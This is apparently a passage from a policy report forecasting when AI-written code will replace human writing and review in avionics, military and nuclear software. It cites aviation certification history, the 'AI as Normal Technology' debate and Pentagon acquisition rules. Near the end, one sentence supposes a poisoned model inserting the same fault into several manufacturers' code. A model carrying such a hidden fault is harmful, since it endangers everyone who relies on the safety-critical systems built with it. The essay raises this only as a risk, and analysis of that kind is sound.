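Anthropic passed its writing date sometime between February 2025 and May 2026. The customer-support company that He et al. studied had passed its writing date by April 2026 but not its checking date, because people still reviewed about two thirds of its code changes. Nobody publishes similar figures for weapons or airliners. The Pentagon now requires teams to record the models they use, so it could at least count its programs that contain AI-written code.

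### Three earlier techniques in aviation

Aviation has usually adopted new ways of building software long after other industries. One example is *object-oriented* code, in which programmers bundle data with the operations that work on it. DO-178B, the 1992 guidance, does not mention it. Hayhurst and Holloway, in *Considering Object Oriented Technology in Aviation Applications*, report that few airborne systems used it in 2003, when it was already popular elsewhere. The FAA and NASA had begun a joint project on it in 2001 and collected 96 concerns. AEA, a trade association for aircraft electronics firms, dates the FAA's handbook on the subject to the 2004 fiscal year. RTCA published formal guidance in December 2011, the *Object-Oriented Technology and Related Techniques Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*.

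Part of the difficulty was tracing requirements to code. The committee behind DO-178B had in mind programs in which each routine does one job, so engineers could link a requirement to a routine, but object-oriented programs often spread the work for one requirement across several kinds of object. Engineers at a 2003 workshop also doubted that the benefits of object-oriented programming seen in ordinary software would carry over to critical software. Some thought the existing guidance was sufficient, while others, including some regulators, wanted more. In the meantime, a company could use object-oriented programming if it answered the authority's concerns in a separate paper for its project.

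The second technique was generating code from diagrams. *Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, reports that Airbus and the electrical company Merlin Gerin supported the start of SCADE in the mid-1990s, and that its first qualified code generator appeared in 1999. Formal guidance on this technique came later in DO-331, one of the supplements to DO-178C listed in Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178C brings modern technology to safety-critical software development*. By then, Airbus was already using a qualified generator to produce most of its flight-control code under the older guidance.

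The third was the *multicore* processor, which runs several programs at once on separate cores. The cores share memory, so one program can slow another down in ways that are hard to predict. The Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators, issued a position paper, *Multi-core Processors* (2016), with a note that it was not official policy. Companies followed it anyway until EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) replaced it in Europe. The FAA issued its version two years later, as Rapita Systems notes.

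| Technique | Starting point | Formal guidance | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-oriented code | FAA and NASA project, 2001 | December 2011 | 10 |
| Code generated from diagrams | First qualified SCADE generator, 1999 | 2011 | 12 |
| Multicore processors | Regulators' position paper, November 2016 | January 2022 in Europe, January 2024 in the US | 5 and 7 |

Three cases make a very small sample, and two of them are not independent, because RTCA held both supplements until its first revision of the guidance in 19 years. The starting points also differ. SCADE's is the release of a product that companies could use on critical code, while the other two are dates from the regulators' early work, because the date of first serious use is unclear. The table also leaves out techniques that companies abandoned or that needed no special guidance.

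If AI-written code followed the same pattern from July 2024, when the FAA's roadmap discussed AI as a development tool, formal guidance would arrive between 2029 and 2036. But the SCADE case shows that people can stop writing most of the code long before such guidance arrives.

AI-written code could gain acceptance faster than object-oriented code and multicore processors did, because the finished program is still an ordinary one. Object-oriented code changed how requirements map onto a program, and multicore processors changed how the program runs. Acceptance could also take longer, because if a committee needed five years to write guidance, the models would be replaced many times before it finished.

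### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish AI methods, such as a new kind of model, from the applications companies build with them and from adoption, which is people's use of those applications. Methods can improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, and to be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences.

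Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal or insurance risk. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques, and none are built on the technology behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because testers struggle to anticipate every condition in which a complex model will operate. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation the tool could use the doctor's suspicion of sepsis as a clue.

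Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved with practice, but AlphaZero took hours and the cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely test bad cars on public roads. Electricity's effect on productivity was hard to see for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines.

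The list of 50 uses covers learned components, so it is weak evidence about AI that writes code. The other two comparisons apply better. Confidence in a new way of writing critical code also has to come partly from years of service. An aircraft maker that uses an agent only to write the code will save little until it reorganises how it writes and checks requirements.

### What the critics dispute

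*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, rejects the comparison with electricity and personal computers and argues that AI is closer to social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years. It also challenges the essay's claims about software, since some companies were writing very little code by hand within a year of the essay's publication. The reply is right about ordinary software, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effect on real software engineering was "modest" is out of date.

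But the reply also concedes that they might be completely right about slow institutions. Its main objection is that slow adoption doesn't make AI a normal technology. That dispute hardly affects how quickly a certification authority will act.

The reply's example of chess is more relevant. Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 and then argued for two decades that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person had stopped adding anything. Human reviewers of AI-written code could also stop adding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which the machine wins through speed. For critical software, it probably matters more that chess has exact rules for who has won. A formal specification is a similarly exact rule for judging a program, so people may soon add little by checking code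 against it. But no such rule can settle whether a brake controller should tolerate a 60-millisecond gap in a sensor signal.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but is much more worried about its dangers. In their reply to him, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. This gives armed forces a reason to hurry, since an enemy could use AI to find a flaw in a radar's software quickly, while the fix would still have to wait for a reviewer.

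### Why armed forces may not wait

Rapid changes to the software in drones, command systems and logistics proved critical in Ukraine and Gaza, according to *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies report written at the request of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If an enemy changes its radio jamming every month, a drone update that takes six months to approve is useless by the time it arrives. The Atlantic Council's *Commission on Software Defined Warfare Final Report* (2025) starts from the same concern, that internal barriers keep the Defense Department from deploying advanced software.

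The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of using the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It also let officials waive obstacles that aren't required by statute. The department is far from meeting the goal, since ChatGPT took 203 days to go from announcement to availability on an unclassified network. Still, the strategy shows that the department's leaders will lean toward granting exceptions when programs ask for them.

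Security approval is also changing. Under a *continuous authorization to operate*, an official approves a team's development process and monitoring, and the team can then release updates without a new security decision each time. The Pentagon has made this part of its Software Acquisition Pathway, its 2020 rules for buying software in short, repeated cycles. A military program could therefore stop needing security approval for each update while people still read every change. Continuous authorization does not cover safety, so an official must still accept the risk of a dangerous function.

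A shortage of engineers with security clearances would have the same effect. The National Academies committee found that tight budgets and security rules limit what defence developers can do and may put off talented ones, and it recommended a review of the department's clearance policies. A coding agent on a secret network could do the work of an unfilled post. But its reviewer needs a clearance too, so a program that automates only the writing of code will be short of cleared reviewers instead.

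The most important pressure to reduce people's role may come from AI that produces the evidence. Critical software is slow to build largely because it needs trace links, test reports and safety arguments, all of which agents can draft. The committee generally advises preferring evidence that a program can verify over documents that people vet by hand. In the ideal it describes, the team updates the assurance case with every change and software reviews it often. A company that got close to this could shorten a project by months without any authority relaxing a rule.

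### How ready the Pentagon is

In March 2025 Hegseth ordered almost all of the department's software programs onto the Software Acquisition Pathway. The National Academies committee called the pathway a significant step, but about five years after the department created it, the committee could not tell how many programs were following it, particularly for weapons. Orders from the top evidently take years to change how programs work, and an order to adopt coding agents would probably be just as slow to take effect.

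The committee also considers formal verification mature enough for critical components and notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have applied it with great success. It saw no sign of such methods in the department's own systems, although some classified programs may use them. Programs without experience in formal verification would struggle to use AI-written proofs.

The National Academies committee gave no advice about how to use AI as a programmer, because the technology was changing too fast, and asked for a further study. It did conclude that human review was "likely to be essential", for two reasons. The first was that AI-written code often had security holes. The committee cited a test in which about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot was vulnerable, along with a best score of 64.6% on a common software benchmark in March 2025. Models have improved so much since then that these figures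 no longer support the conclusion. The second was that somebody has to decide what the software should do, and English requirements are ambiguous whether a person or an AI turns them into code. Better models do not remove that problem. The committee suggests that people could have AI build a throwaway version first, use it to find out what they want, and then write durable requirements for the real program.

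In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway gives program offices enough guidance. They followed two hypothetical programs through the planning stage, one for a learned component that recommends targets and one for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they assessed the guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight. For the targeting system, the guidance was explicit about testing but only partly adequate on the other four concerns. For the flight planner, it was generally adequate.

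If a coding agent wrote the flight planner, the finished software would still be conventional, so the same guidance would probably apply. Lugo and Davis did not examine that case. They also worked only with invented programs, and one person made all the judgements. Their result still suggests that the pathway's written rules are not the main obstacle to AI-written code. The bigger obstacles are getting models onto secret networks and producing the evidence that critical functions require. Earlier studies they cite also identify old certification processes and a lack of trained staff as obstacles.

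### What could keep people in place

A serious accident would probably do the most to delay the removal of people from the process. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The software at fault had largely done what its requirements called for. Congress still responded by tightening the FAA's oversight of the manufacturers' employees who approve work on the agency's behalf. If AI had written that software, regulators might well have restricted the use of AI even though the mistake lay in the requirements.

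Accidents don't always bring people back into the process, however. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators left the trading automated and added circuit breakers, which halt it when prices move too fast. After an accident with AI-written code, an authority could similarly require an independent safeguard instead of having a person read the code.

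Old equipment also slows change. The A320 airliner was certified in early 1988, according to Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), and aircraft in that family still fly. The owners of such a system mostly make small changes to approved code. An agent saves little time when the change is to a single value, such as from 20 to 10, but a new development process could require the company to make its case to the authority again.

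Authorities also have limited staff, most of whom would be new to coding agents. In 2003, the engineers at the workshop on object-oriented code worried whether regulators had enough training. Hayhurst and Holloway also note that a company's choice of technique affects how many reviews the FAA holds and how long they take. A company might keep human checkers just because the authority already understands that arrangement and approves it faster. Liability is another reason, since human checks are easier to defend in court than a process no judge has seen before.

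### A rough timetable by kind of software

The dates below are estimates based on judgement, not on a statistical model, and the later ones could easily be wrong by a decade. They apply to new software in the United States and Europe.

| Kind of software | AI writes most new code | Most changes go in unread | Most releases have no named approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial software | 2025–2027 | 2027–2030 | 2028–2033 |
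| Military office tools | 2026–2028 | 2028–2032 | 2029–2035 |
| Military logistics with no effect on safety | 2027–2030 | 2029–2034 | 2031–2038 |
| Civil avionics, levels A and B | 2029–2035 | 2034–2045 | No date in sight |
| Weapon control | 2029–2036 | 2033–2045 | No date in sight |
| Nuclear protection | 2032–2042 | After 2040, if ever | No date in sight |

People will probably stay in the process only slightly longer for military office tools than for commercial software. Failures in these tools mostly waste time, approved models already run on the unclassified network, and the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction doesn't require a person to review changes to less critical functions. People will stay a little longer for logistics software because some of it handles secret data.

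In avionics, AI could take over writing code fairly early, because code generators already produce much of the flight-control code and civil manufacturers can use the newest models without crossing an air gap. People will keep checking the code for much longer, since nobody has shown how to qualify an AI reviewer. People will probably leave the process first for limiters and mode logic.

Weapon programs may start using AI-written code later than avionics programs, because many need a model that runs on a classified network, but they could give up human checking sooner. A government official can accept the risk of incomplete analysis, and a war would give that official a strong reason to do so, while a civil regulator has no comparable reason to hurry.

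Nuclear protection software comes last mainly because there is little to gain from automating it. A reactor's shutdown program is usually small and seldom changes, so automating its checking would save an operator a few weeks of work every few years. Operators are not opposed to automatic coding itself, since Colaço and colleagues list a nuclear standard among those SCADE's generator has met.

There is no foreseeable date for ending human approval of the last three kinds, because signing takes very little time and the law requires someone to be accountable for the product. A company that had automated all the checking would gain almost nothing more by removing the person who signs.

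The event that would most clearly bring these dates forward is an aviation authority accepting an AI reviewer's result in place of a human review on level A or B software. Other companies would copy the argument, which could bring the avionics checking date forward by five years or more. A trial that planted faults, including wrong requirements, in real critical code could have a similar effect if AI reviewers missed fewer of them than engineers did. For weapons, the signs of an earlier date would be everyday use of a coding agent on a secret network and routine exceptions to the Pentagon's rule on human approval. A war between major powers could produce both within months.

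Other developments would push the dates back. If investigators traced a fatal crash to code that no person had read, regulators would probably require human readers again for years, at least in that industry. It would be worse if one poisoned model were found to have put the same fault into several manufacturers' products, because that would cast doubt on every program the model had written or checked. The dates would also be later if the next few generations of models kept getting better at code but not at noticing when a requirement is wrong.
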